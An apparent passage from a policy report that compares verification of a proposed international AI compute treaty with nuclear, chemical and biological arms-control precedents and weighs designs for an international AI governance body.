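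It would also make factory inspections more demanding. Inspectors would have to count and track the chips, as under an ordinary registry, and also confirm that each design was inference-only and that the factory had built it as drawn. Baker and colleagues consider matching a finished chip to its design an unsolved problem. But there would be far fewer factories than data centres to check.

Fithian is more optimistic because cheating would have to happen on such a large scale. He estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its most advanced model on sale, on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months. Matching that in secret would be very hard today. If each chip performed like an H100 at 40% utilisation, the run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The true figure is probably higher because the chips are newer.

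That argument may not hold for ten years, though. If training became three times as efficient each year, a developer could match Astra after three years with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which 10,000 H100s could complete in under eight weeks. After six years, 1,000 H100s could do it in about three weeks. A model better than Astra would need more compute, and efficiency gains might slow if researchers had fewer chips for experiments. Still, the paper itself says that the length of the pause depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Governments would probably need some limits on research as well to be confident that the pause would last a decade.

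Inference-only chips could also help a cheat with hidden training chips. Programmable inference chips could run a model's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning, so the hidden chips would only have to compute the updates. Chips with fixed parameters would be much less useful for this because they couldn't load the updated model. They could still produce text for training another model, although distilling an approved model would not by itself take anyone beyond the frontier.

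During a halt to training, developers could also improve results through extra inference, which a large fleet of inference chips would make cheaper. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI while models are running, argues that certifying how a model produced a given output becomes more important as inference takes over some of the work of training, but that this certification still needs research and development. A treaty based on inference-only chips would therefore need some control over which models the chips ran and how much computation each user could buy.

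## How arms-control treaties have verified limits

The closest precedent for a compute threshold is a limit on the size of nuclear explosions. On 3 July 1974, President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, in which their countries agreed not to conduct underground nuclear weapon tests with yields above 150 kilotons. A kiloton is the explosive energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT, and 150 kilotons is roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The legality of a test, like that of a training run under a compute threshold, depended on a number that the other government had to estimate from a distance.

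The 150-kiloton limit had little to do with verification. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the US arms-control agency recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Henry Kissinger then raised the offer to 150 because the defence secretary insisted on at least that much. Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of the three limits, but the highest interfered least with American weapons programmes.

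The limit also did not apply until 31 March 1976, which gave both countries almost two years to test bigger designs. In that time, the United States tested prototypes with two to seven times the permitted yield. A compute cap with a long lead time would similarly encourage a rush to complete larger training runs before it took effect.

### The quarrel over yield

Under the original treaty, each side relied on its own satellites and seismometers and promised not to interfere with the other's. An underground explosion sends waves through the earth. Seismologists average the strength of these waves at many stations to get a magnitude, *M*, and convert it into a yield, *q*, with a formula based on past explosions of known size:

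*M* = *A* + *B* log *q* + bias correction

The bias correction adjusts for differences in geology. Hot rock deep under the Nevada test site absorbs much of an explosion's seismic energy, while the cold, old rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it well, so the same bomb produces a stronger seismic signal there. American seismologists had known about this since the 1960s. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device in Alaska, and the formula used for Nevada tests gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

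In 1976 the US Air Force began to report Soviet tests well above the limit. The Carter administration protested in private, and Moscow rejected the charge. A year later the Air Force's scientific panel agreed that the estimates needed a bias correction, but it chose one about half as large as the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. Van der Vink and Paine blame this choice for the US government's repeated accusations from 1981 to 1990 that the Soviet Union had probably broken the treaty. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) also traced the claims of cheating to a failure to allow properly for geology.

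Estimates also varied at random. American officials described their seismic methods as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of the readings for a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. The table shows how often a single test would appear to break the limit, assuming the geological correction is right and the errors follow the usual log-normal distribution. The last column is for a method accurate to within a factor of 1.3.

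| True yield | Reads above 150 kt (factor of 2) | Reads above 150 kt (factor of 1.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 kt | 13% | 0.1% |
| 150 kt | 50% | 50% |
| 200 kt | 79% | 98% |
| 300 kt | 97.5% | Almost 100% |

As the table shows, a 300-kiloton Soviet test had only a 1 in 40 chance of measuring within the limit, and nobody could know beforehand whether the estimate would be too high or too low. Some officials were therefore wrong to tell Congress that a factor-of-two uncertainty let the Soviet Union test at up to 300 kilotons undetected. But tests exactly at the limit would measure above it half the time, so no single reading could prove a violation.

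Evidence about compliance came from the pattern across many nuclear tests. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, reported in the *Executive Summary* of its 1988 study that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central yield estimates above 150 kilotons. The same method put about as many American tests above that level. Both results were what one would expect if neither country had exceeded the limit.

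The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued the opposite. It noted that most of the suspicious readings came from one area, Shagan River in Kazakhstan, and claimed that the Carter administration had introduced the geological correction to avoid a confrontation. But the clustering is weak evidence, because an error in the correction for that area would also produce it. Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory with no obvious interest in clearing the Soviet Union, found Soviet testing consistent with the limit. In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests. For the four that van der Vink and Paine could check, readings from a station in Norway agreed with the published yields to within 30%.

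For a compute treaty, the geological error is more worrying than random error, which can be reduced by combining several independent methods. Two methods that are each accurate to a factor of two are together accurate to a factor of 1.6, and three to a factor of 1.5. More readings would not have corrected the geological error, because the rock under Kazakhstan biased every estimate in the same direction. A wrong assumption about how efficiently a rival's chips run would similarly bias estimates of its training compute. The nuclear remedy was to calibrate with explosions of known yield at each test site. The equivalent for compute would be to run an agreed training job on each type of chip and record the time, power and network traffic it takes.

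The Nixon and Ford administrations relied on the pattern over many nuclear tests to judge Soviet compliance. They tolerated uncertainty about individual tests because an occasional oversized one would not have gained the Soviet Union much. This approach is harder to copy in an AI treaty. If a single training run could be catastrophic, inspectors can't wait for a pattern to emerge.

### A monitoring threshold beneath a cap

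The original protocol would have allowed calibration, since it required the two sides to exchange geological data and the yields of past tests. But the exchange was only due after ratification, and several senators were reluctant to ratify because they doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately. The exchange did not take place until 1988. A treaty that delays technical cooperation until after ratification can stall in this way.

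President Reagan wanted a different method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which it shortens indicates the yield. The administration expected the estimates to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3. The Office of Technology Assessment thought calibrated seismic methods could be about as accurate and would not require foreigners at every test.

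In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country let the other's scientists try the method at its test site. According to press reports, cable measurements in Nevada gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons for the American explosion, above the legal limit, while distant Soviet seismometers gave 140. The US government insisted that the test was legal, and it may well have been, since both figures are within CORRTEX's margin of error. The two sides had agreed in the 1970s that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would lead to consultations but would not count as violations. A compute cap would need a similar rule for runs whose compute the two governments measure slightly differently.

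The 1990 protocol kept the 150-kiloton cap and added two lower thresholds for verification. If one side planned a test above 35 kilotons, the other could send inspectors to the site to check the rock and the host's technical data. If the planned yield was above 50 kilotons, the inspecting side could measure the explosion with cables beside the bomb or at agreed seismic stations in the host country. Each June the two governments exchanged forecasts of the following year's tests above each threshold. The testing side also gave at least 200 days' notice of any test open to these checks, and the other side had 20 days to decide whether to come.

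The monitoring thresholds applied to the yield the host declared, so a government could have declared 49 kilotons and exploded 160. That lie would have been risky because the thresholds were well below the 150-kiloton cap. With a calibrated seismic method accurate to a factor of two, a 150-kiloton explosion has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being measured at 50 kilotons or less. A monitoring threshold should therefore be below the cap by more than the likely measurement error.

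The MIRI draft and *A Narrow Path* both set the cap at 100 times the monitoring threshold, a far wider gap than errors in counting FLOP should require. Some of the gap allows for progress in training efficiency. If efficiency triples each year, in just over four years a run at the monitoring threshold will achieve what takes a run at the cap today.

For the first five years, another provision let each side measure two of the other's largest tests in any year when fewer than two exceeded the 50-kiloton threshold. This was meant to build confidence and improve each side's remote methods. A compute treaty could similarly let inspectors examine a few of each country's largest runs every year, even if none crossed the monitoring threshold.

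The protocol had little chance to be used, because the Soviet Union held its last test on 24 October 1990, seven weeks before the treaty entered into force, and Congress suspended American testing in 1992. CORRTEX could not have found a secret test, because it needs a hole next to the bomb. Any method that works only at a declared data centre has the same limitation.

Van der Vink and Paine conclude that opponents of a complete test ban used the argument about accuracy to delay one. They were not neutral, since they defend seismic monitoring and both of their organisations had helped to set up seismic stations in the Soviet Union. But they quote a former Pentagon official who said that people in the government saw the limitations of CORRTEX as virtues, because time spent on it delayed further restrictions. They also point out that the agencies judging whether a test ban could be verified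 opposed one.

### Declaring at 30 tonnes, inspecting at 200

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers some chemicals that are also ordinary industrial products. It sorts chemicals into three schedules, and those in Schedule 3 have large civilian uses. One is phosgene, a First World War poison gas that companies now use to make plastics. The convention does not cap how much phosgene a company may produce for peaceful purposes.

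The Chemical Weapons Convention has two thresholds for oversight. A state must declare a site if a plant there makes more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year. Inspectors may visit only if the site makes more than 200 tonnes, according to the verification annex as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. The treaty body's staff choose among these larger sites at random.

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets lower thresholds for more dangerous chemicals. *Thresholds*, from India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention, explains that inspections generally begin at ten times the amount that triggers a declaration. For Schedule 2, which covers chemicals with fewer civilian uses, they begin at 10 kilograms to 10 tonnes a year, depending on the chemical. A lower compute threshold for models trained on biological data follows the same idea and has the same weakness,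 because somebody has to put each chemical or model in the right category.

A compute treaty could save inspectors' time by requiring only a short declaration for models above 10^24 FLOP and a full audit for those above 10^25, since far fewer models have passed the higher threshold. The declarations would also show inspectors who was close to that threshold.

However, the chemical rules for adding up amounts would not suit AI. The 200-tonne total counts only chemicals that the site makes more than 30 tonnes of. A site that made 29 tonnes each of eight chemicals would produce 232 tonnes and declare nothing. That may be tolerable for separate chemicals, but several small training runs can contribute to one model, so a compute treaty has to add them up.

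### Challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections, which can reach sites that a government has concealed instead of declaring. Under Article IX, any party can request an inspection of any place on another party's territory, and the suspected government has no right to refuse. The Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can stop an inspection it considers frivolous or abusive, but only within 12 hours and by a three-quarters majority.

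The host can still protect its secrets through "managed access". It may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or let inspectors choose only some of the rooms to enter, as long as it makes a reasonable effort to show in other ways that it is complying. These rules would need rewriting for AI, because inspectors at a data centre would need to examine the computers themselves.

The timetable is also too slow. The host may receive 12 hours' notice before the team lands, and can then take up to 108 hours to let it inside the disputed site. In those five days, a chemical plant would struggle to remove every trace of a nerve agent, but a data centre could delete a model and start a permitted job. The chips would be much harder to move, so inspectors could still find an undeclared cluster.

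No government is known to have requested a challenge inspection in almost 30 years, although successive review conferences have asked the OPCW's staff to stay ready for one (OPCW, 2025). The reasons are probably political. A request is a public accusation, it may reveal how the accuser learned about the site, and the accused can respond with a request of its own. If the inspectors arrive late and find nothing, the accused government will seem to have been officially cleared. Governments also have quieter options, such as asking for clarification.

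Syria was the obvious case for a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. According to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, Syria joined the convention in 2013 and declared a chemical weapons programme that the OPCW was thought to have eliminated by 2016. Investigators later established that Syria had used chemical weapons several times since 2014. In April 2018, after an attack on the town of Douma, a coalition led by the United States bombed suspected chemical sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection instead.

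An inspection might have settled the status of particular buildings, but it would not necessarily have found what the government was hiding. In 2025, a new Syrian government finally promised to cooperate fully in dismantling the rest of the programme.

The right to request an inspection may deter some governments from cheating, despite the lack of requests. But a compute treaty shouldn't depend on accusations alone. Random and routine inspections let inspectors visit sites without one government accusing another.

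### Counting plutonium, and what Iraq hid

Nuclear safeguards are the most developed system for checking that a civilian technology stays civilian. Countries that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must accept checks on all their nuclear material by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA aims to detect in good time if anyone diverts a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. A significant quantity is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

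Inspectors look for missing material in much the same way as an accountant looks for missing money:

unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 30, it should have 110 left. If inspectors find 109.5, half a kilogram is unaccounted for. It might be a measurement error or residue in the pipes, or someone might have taken it.

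This method is less reliable at larger plants. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, its total could be off by 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also use cameras, seals and more frequent stocktaking.

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in a tank because each one is a separate object with a serial number, so a careful count has no measurement error. The computation they perform has to be measured, as the plutonium does, and the measurement can be wrong. For a company with 100,000 H100s, a 1% error in measuring a year's computation would amount to about 13 times the MIRI cap.

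Iraq showed that inspectors can confirm that a state's declarations are correct and still miss a weapons programme. Throughout the 1980s, IAEA inspectors checked Iraq's declared nuclear material and reported no diversion. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha, the research centre the inspectors were visiting. Inspectors uncovered the full programme only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. Until then, they had few practical means of finding out whether Iraq's declarations were complete.

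In 1997 the IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a further, voluntary agreement. Countries that accept it must also declare their uranium mines, their research on the nuclear fuel cycle, and the factories that make specialised equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice. If they are already at a nuclear site, they can ask to see any other building there within two hours. They can also wipe surfaces and test the dust, which may reveal past enrichment. Iran stopped applying the protocol in 2021.

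Proposals to track AI chips from the factory would extend checks to the supply chain, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's Additional Protocol does for nuclear material. The protocol also lets inspectors who are already at a site visit other buildings there on two hours' notice. A similar rule would be useful for AI, since a company could run a secret cluster in the next hall of a declared data centre. But AI chips leave no equivalent of the uranium dust that nuclear inspectors sample. Once someone has wiped a chip's memory, nothing on its surface indicates which model it trained.

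### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It created no inspectorate and set no thresholds. A government that suspects another of cheating can consult it or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, hiding much of it in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but couldn't demand a visit, and Russia did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992. By then defectors had described the programme, which had involved tens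 of thousands of people. Large secret projects can therefore stay hidden for years, even though each additional person who knows makes a leak more likely.

Governments then tried to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention. An expert group examined 21 possible measures, from satellite surveillance to sampling on site, and reported in 1993 that some of them would help. Negotiators met 24 times between 1995 and 2001 and produced a 210-page draft protocol with routine visits to declared facilities and investigations of suspected ones. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and the approach behind it, arguing that the protocol would not improve compliance and would harm American security and business interests. The talks then collapsed. Critics, including the biologist Matthew Meselson, thought the decision undermined the effort to stop the spread of biological weapons.

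A small biological weapons project can look like a vaccine laboratory, so inspectors could easily have visited one and found nothing. But inspections might have made it much riskier to run a program as large as the Soviet Union's Biopreparat. The more useful lesson for AI may be that a compute treaty that leaves verification for later risks never getting it. By 2001, a large biotechnology industry had grown up with trade secrets to protect, and the Biological Weapons Convention was already in force, so governments that disliked inspections could refuse them and keep the treaty.

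The test ban did get its verification, 16 years after it was signed. Compliance was easier to verify because a 150-kiloton explosion registers on seismometers around the world, whereas a fermenter looks much the same whether it is making beer, vaccine or anthrax. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places AI computing between these cases, because a big cluster is visible but a forbidden training run looks like a permitted one from outside.

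### Assurance and secrecy

Inspectors who see enough to reassure one government may also see things the other wants to keep secret. In early 1963 this conflict helped prevent a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect suspicious events. It asked for seven inspections a year, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, wary of espionage, offered three. The treaty they signed that summer banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground.

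Science couldn't settle the number of inspections, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 100 ambiguous tremors occur each year, five of them are secret tests, and inspectors visit some of the tremors at random. Three visits would give them a 14% chance of finding at least one test, and seven would give them a 31% chance. Good intelligence about where to look would raise both chances. Whether either is enough depends on how much harm five secret tests would do and how badly each side wants the treaty. Daley describes each number as a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept.

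Daley argues that this problem is worse for AI because improving one part of verification can make another worse. To confirm that a training run stayed below a threshold, inspectors may want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The same facts indicate how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power and which sites do military work. Better analysis helps inspectors check compliance, but it also lets them deduce more from the same data. Even a series of reports stating only that a laboratory has complied could reveal the timing of its experiments. A government also has to consider what a rival could learn by analysing stored records with the AI available in five years.

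The likely response is to hand over less. This leaves more doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents of the treaty can use to demand stricter checks. Stricter checks require more access, which makes the other side more worried about spying. Daley concludes that a better monitoring system can therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

The test-ban dispute partly fits this pattern. Opponents of a ban raised the real technical problem that a country can muffle a small explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. They assumed this would be easy, while supporters assumed it would be hard and dangerous, but neither assumption followed from the measurements alone.

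Daley suggests a system in which inspectors learn only whether the inspected side is complying, and that side can check what they collected and kept. He calls this "filterability" and admits that nobody knows whether it would withstand a determined state. Schemes that give inspectors hashes and sealed reports instead of data are attempts at it. He also suggests that both sides test monitoring equipment together before they negotiate, using agreed cheating scenarios and publishing the margins of error.

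Joint testing has a good precedent. In 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to install seismic stations around the test site in Kazakhstan, while their governments were still arguing about what such stations could do. An official group of scientists from many countries spent two decades developing the methods that went into the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI developers could change their methods several times in two decades, so Daley wants short cycles of testing that governments can revise.

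### Are chips like fissile material?

Supporters of the nuclear comparison point to the supply chain: frontier AI needs large numbers of specialised chips that very few companies can make, much as a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) compared AI with three types of nuclear agreement. He concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying AI limits would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors had managed. This preparation includes developing secure and affordable ways to check what chips have done, most of which still need research.

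Hidden chips lose their value faster than hidden plutonium. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, while chips wear out and newer ones outperform them. If inspectors controlled every chip factory, a secret cluster would slowly fall behind newer ones, though better training methods could make up for that.

The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, calls it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap. It sees AI as a general-purpose technology whose industrial inputs countries compete over. This is a stronger objection to a cap than to a duty to declare. Phosgene is a general-purpose industrial chemical too, and for decades inspectors have visited the plants that make it. But they only need to establish that nobody is turning it into weapons, which would take further steps that they can look for. With AI,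 the forbidden computation may differ from the permitted one only in amount.

Compute would also be harder to monitor because the world has more than 20 million frontier AI chips, compared with a little over 400 working power reactors. Companies use these chips for everything from customer service to drug research. Few people outside the nuclear industry notice an IAEA visit, but a compute treaty would affect cloud companies and their customers in dozens of countries. Inspectors would also be working close to some of the world's most valuable trade secrets.

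A more basic difference is that AI models can easily be copied. When South Africa gave up its six nuclear weapons, inspectors could check that the uranium from them was still there. If a government deletes an illegal model, inspectors can't confirm that nobody has kept a copy on a few hard disks. They therefore have to detect violations earlier than nuclear inspectors do. For material that is almost ready to use in a bomb, the IAEA aims to detect a diversion within about a month. An AI inspector who discovered an illegal training run a month after it ended would be far too late to stop someone from copying the model.

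The amount of compute needed for a dangerous capability also falls over time, unlike the amount of material needed for a bomb, which depends on unchanging physics. If the significant quantity of uranium-235 shrank by a factor of three each year, as the compute needed for a given capability has, it would drop from 25 kilograms to less than one in three years. The IAEA would need more sensitive instruments and access to many more laboratories, and these would soon be inadequate too.

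Lowering a treaty limit as monitoring improves would be harder for AI than for nuclear tests. In the test-ban debate, the Office of Technology Assessment suggested starting with a limit of 10 kilotons, which both sides could already monitor well, then lowering it as they built a network to detect explosions of one or two kilotons and gained confidence in it. An AI treaty could similarly start with a cap of 10^27 FLOP and lower it as inspectors learned to find smaller clusters. Nuclear negotiators could wait for better instruments because a one-kiloton bomb would be no more powerful ten years later. But better training methods produce more capable models from the same compute, so an AI cap has to fall just to hold capability constant. Monitoring would have to improve faster than training methods for the treaty to become stricter over time.

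The comparison with arms control works best for counting chips, setting staggered thresholds and arranging visits, and worst for a permanent cap, where all these differences matter. Daley borrows methods from arms control but warns against assuming that the strategic situation is the same. Some nuclear agreements rested on rough equality and on each side's ability to destroy the other, and an AI race may lack that balance.

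Good instruments alone don't bring about an agreement, either. Uppsala University (2026) finds that governments made no new agreements with verified compliance in the 2000s, and that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor. It argues that verification depends on mutual trust at a time when both sides feel highly vulnerable, and that such a period ended some years after the Cold War. The test ban fits this account fairly well. American engineers developed CORRTEX in the mid-1970s, but the Soviet Union did not agree to try it until December 1987, when relations were improving quickly.

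## Who would run the agreement and respond to breaches

The American–Soviet test ban had no organisation to run it, so each government inspected the other and judged the results for itself. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, IAEA staff inspect on behalf of all the agency's members. Proposals for AI borrow from both arrangements and from civil aviation. The proposals differ most in who can block an inspection or finding that a powerful government dislikes.

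### Four designs

The most familiar proposal is a central agency. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) describes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, monitor companies and data centres, and in time send its own auditors. Like the IAEA, it would have a "dual mandate", meaning that it would also spread the technology's benefits, which would give countries without frontier developers a reason to join.

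If the agency copied the IAEA's procedure, its staff would report a suspected breach to a board of 35 governments. The board would vote and could refer the case to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members could veto action. This process can take years. An exile group revealed Iran's secret nuclear sites in August 2002, the board formally found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, and the Security Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006. If training efficiency tripled each year, it would improve more than a hundredfold between the first and last of those dates.

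Critics of an "IAEA for AI" say that governments don't agree on the danger, that the IAEA has failed, and that software is intangible. Belfield replies that testing will produce evidence about the danger, that most assessments of the IAEA are favourable, and that training depends on physical equipment. Each of the specialised goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three. The dependence on equipment answers the objection about software for training, but not for a finished model that somebody has copied. Belfield concedes that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms or distributed training made huge data centres unnecessary.

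The second design is the conditional treaty's network of national AI security institutes. If a state refused to stop a training run that the institutes judged too risky, nobody could overrule it. In Seoul in 2024, governments agreed to form a network that included ten countries and the EU, by Belfield's count, but not China. He treats it as a first step, because institutes that agree on how to run a test have in effect written a standard.

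The MIRI draft gives most power to an Executive Council that initially has two members, the United States and China. The council appoints a director-general, who runs the technical body. Both members must agree for the council to approve a decision, and either can veto a decision by the technical body. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council can act quickly. If each member had an independent one-in-ten chance of objecting to a typical proposal, two members would both agree 81% of the time, while 15 members would all agree only 21% of the time.

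Other countries would have little say under this arrangement. They could attend some meetings by invitation and suggest amendments, but an amendment would take effect for everybody once the United States and China agreed to it. French laboratories, for example, could become subject to stricter rules than the ones France had signed up to.

The fourth design leaves inspection of companies to national regulators and has an international body inspect the regulators. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions. States would then restrict trade with jurisdictions that lacked a certificate.

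| Design | Who inspects | Who decides | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central agency | The agency's staff | A board of governments, on the IAEA model | A majority of the board, then any permanent member of the Security Council |
| Network of institutes | Each institute, mostly at home | The institutes judge the risk and the state stops the run | The developer's own state |
| US–China council | The technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors | The council | The United States or China |
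| Certification of jurisdictions | National regulators inspect companies; an international body inspects states | The body certifies and each state sets its trade rules | Each state, for its own market |

As a compromise on membership, an AI agency could reserve some board seats for states with frontier developers or chip factories and elect the rest. Trager and colleagues point out that the IAEA guarantees board seats to the ten states most advanced in nuclear technology, as judged by the previous board.

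### How civil aviation audits states

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the main model for certifying jurisdictions. It writes minimum standards for flying. National regulators license pilots and inspect airlines, and ICAO audits those regulators. Its auditors check whether a state has adequate aviation laws and a working licensing system, and whether it resolves safety problems. They can demand information between visits.

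If ICAO believes a state can't properly oversee its airlines, airports or aircraft, it can declare a "Significant Safety Concern". It can't ground airlines itself, but other governments use its findings to decide which airlines to admit. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, assesses other countries against ICAO's standards and can keep their airlines out. China accepts foreign crew licences only if they meet the same standards.

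ICAO's auditors concluded that Thailand's aviation regulator had not vetted the country's airlines properly, and ICAO published a Significant Safety Concern in 2015 after Thailand missed a deadline to fix the problem. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the FAA downgraded Thailand's safety rating later that year. Thailand set up a new regulator and rechecked its airlines. ICAO lifted its warning in 2017, but the United States did not restore Thailand's rating until 2025.

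*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes this kind of monitoring as somewhat intrusive, because auditors may check both that a state has adopted its rules and that it enforces them. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, rates states on 11 practical outcomes. An AI equivalent could ask how many large training runs a regulator had examined, how many it had changed or stopped, and how it would detect an undeclared one.

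Trager and colleagues propose eventually making enforcement a condition of certification, so a country that kept trading with an uncertified one would risk its own certificate. Punishing a violator normally requires governments to act together, but this rule would make punishment the default unless they jointly decided against it. Poorer states could ask the organisation to monitor companies on their behalf, and states with frontier developers could keep foreign inspectors away from their companies' secrets.

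Even a state's respected regulator can make a serious mistake. The FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX, which crashed twice within five months, killing 346 people. In March 2019 China grounded the aircraft, dozens of other countries followed, and the FAA did the same two days after China. Governments rejected the judgement of the most influential aviation regulator, but only after two crashes.

Certification is also a poor way for the United States and China to check each other, because the proposal covers only civilian AI, not military or intelligence projects. If China were certified, Washington would know that Chinese companies faced suitable rules, but not whether the Chinese army was training its own model. Certification looks much more useful for the dozens of countries that host data centres but have no frontier developer.

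### Decisions that can't all wait for unanimity

Whoever runs the agreement has to be able to revise the threshold. In the MIRI draft, the director-general can change a FLOP threshold immediately if delay would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both council members approve it. If training efficiency triples each year, it rises by about 10% in a month, which is small enough to wait for a meeting. The emergency power matters for sudden advances, such as a new method that cuts the compute needed tenfold.

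The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a good procedure for routine changes. Its parties can tighten the schedule for a chemical already listed by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority that includes most developed and most developing countries among those voting. The new schedule normally binds all parties after six months, including those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. A compute treaty could likewise let a large majority lower a cap but require ratification to regulate something new, such as inference.

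Raising a threshold should require unanimity, because a model trained under the looser limit will still exist after the parties restore the old one. The parties can easily undo a one-month reduction, so it should not need unanimous approval.

Ambiguous evidence is harder to respond to. Under the MIRI draft, a government that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Five days is still long for AI, because 100,000 hidden H100s at 40% utilisation could perform 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, 17 times the draft's cap.

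If the explanation is unconvincing, the accuser can ask for a challenge inspection. The council has to approve the inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. Both the accuser and the accused must also approve the inspectors. The host must open the site within 24 hours of the council's decision, and officials may meanwhile search people and vehicles that leave it.

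This is a serious flaw in a draft built around distrust between those two countries. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council objects. In a two-member council, either member could have the right to an inspection. The draft already limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country, which would prevent one side from using them to harass the other.

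The same problem affects decisions about violations. If the council needs consensus to find that a violation has occurred, it will never find against either of its two members. It would be better for the technical body to publish its factual findings by a fixed date and for each government to decide how to respond.

A pause has to be faster than either. The company in the earlier example, with 30,000 H100s, performs about 10^24 FLOP a day, so each day spent arguing over a pause allows as much further training as the MIRI draft permits in an entire run. A ten-day pause would cost about $13 million in idle chips. Suppose the feared accident would do $10 billion of damage, which is an invented figure. The pause would then be worthwhile if it removed a risk of more than 0.13%. One official should therefore be able to order a short pause, with a review before anyone extends it.

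Under the MIRI draft, the technical body can order a pause when it sees worrying capabilities, but the United States and China, as council members, can each veto its decisions. The draft would let China refuse to allow an American training run to begin, and would then let the United States veto an order to pause a run that China had allowed.

All states need to agree on confidentiality rules before the treaty takes effect, since none will admit inspectors first and negotiate confidentiality afterwards. Scher and colleagues would allow more automated checks and less foreign access at sensitive sites, such as military data centres. They would also have challenge inspectors pass on only information relevant to compliance. But the same treaty article also has the technical body give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. A third country that declared its data centres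 would therefore, in practice, be giving that information to US and Chinese intelligence services.

Trager and colleagues also mention the worry that less advanced states may use an international agency to learn technological secrets, as some are believed to have done at the IAEA. Certification reduces this risk by keeping inspectors out of companies. The other designs must rely on sealed reports and similar methods, most of which are still experimental.

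### Which designs need an independent regulator in China

*A Narrow Path* proposes that national regulators be adequately independent of political decision-making and have the power to close projects and revoke licences. A common objection is that no such regulator could exist in China, where the Communist Party controls the ministries and the courts. Local governments may also protect companies that bring growth and prestige. When the central government tried to reduce air pollution in the 2010s, some officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions or disabled monitors, until it sent its own inspectors.

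The objection is right about independence, but a regulator can be independent of the companies it regulates and the local officials who favor them without being independent of the national leadership. China could achieve much of the first kind of independence through central inspectors backed by the Party. Its civil nuclear industry has a generally good safety record under state regulators, and the IAEA inspects some of its facilities.

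The second kind would be of limited use to a foreign rival. China's leaders can order a regulator to be strict if they want to comply, or put the project in a military laboratory that the regulator never sees if they want to cheat. An American president could do much the same with a classified programme. American regulators are not fully insulated from politics either. In February 2025 President Trump ordered the independent agencies to submit their main regulations to the White House for review.

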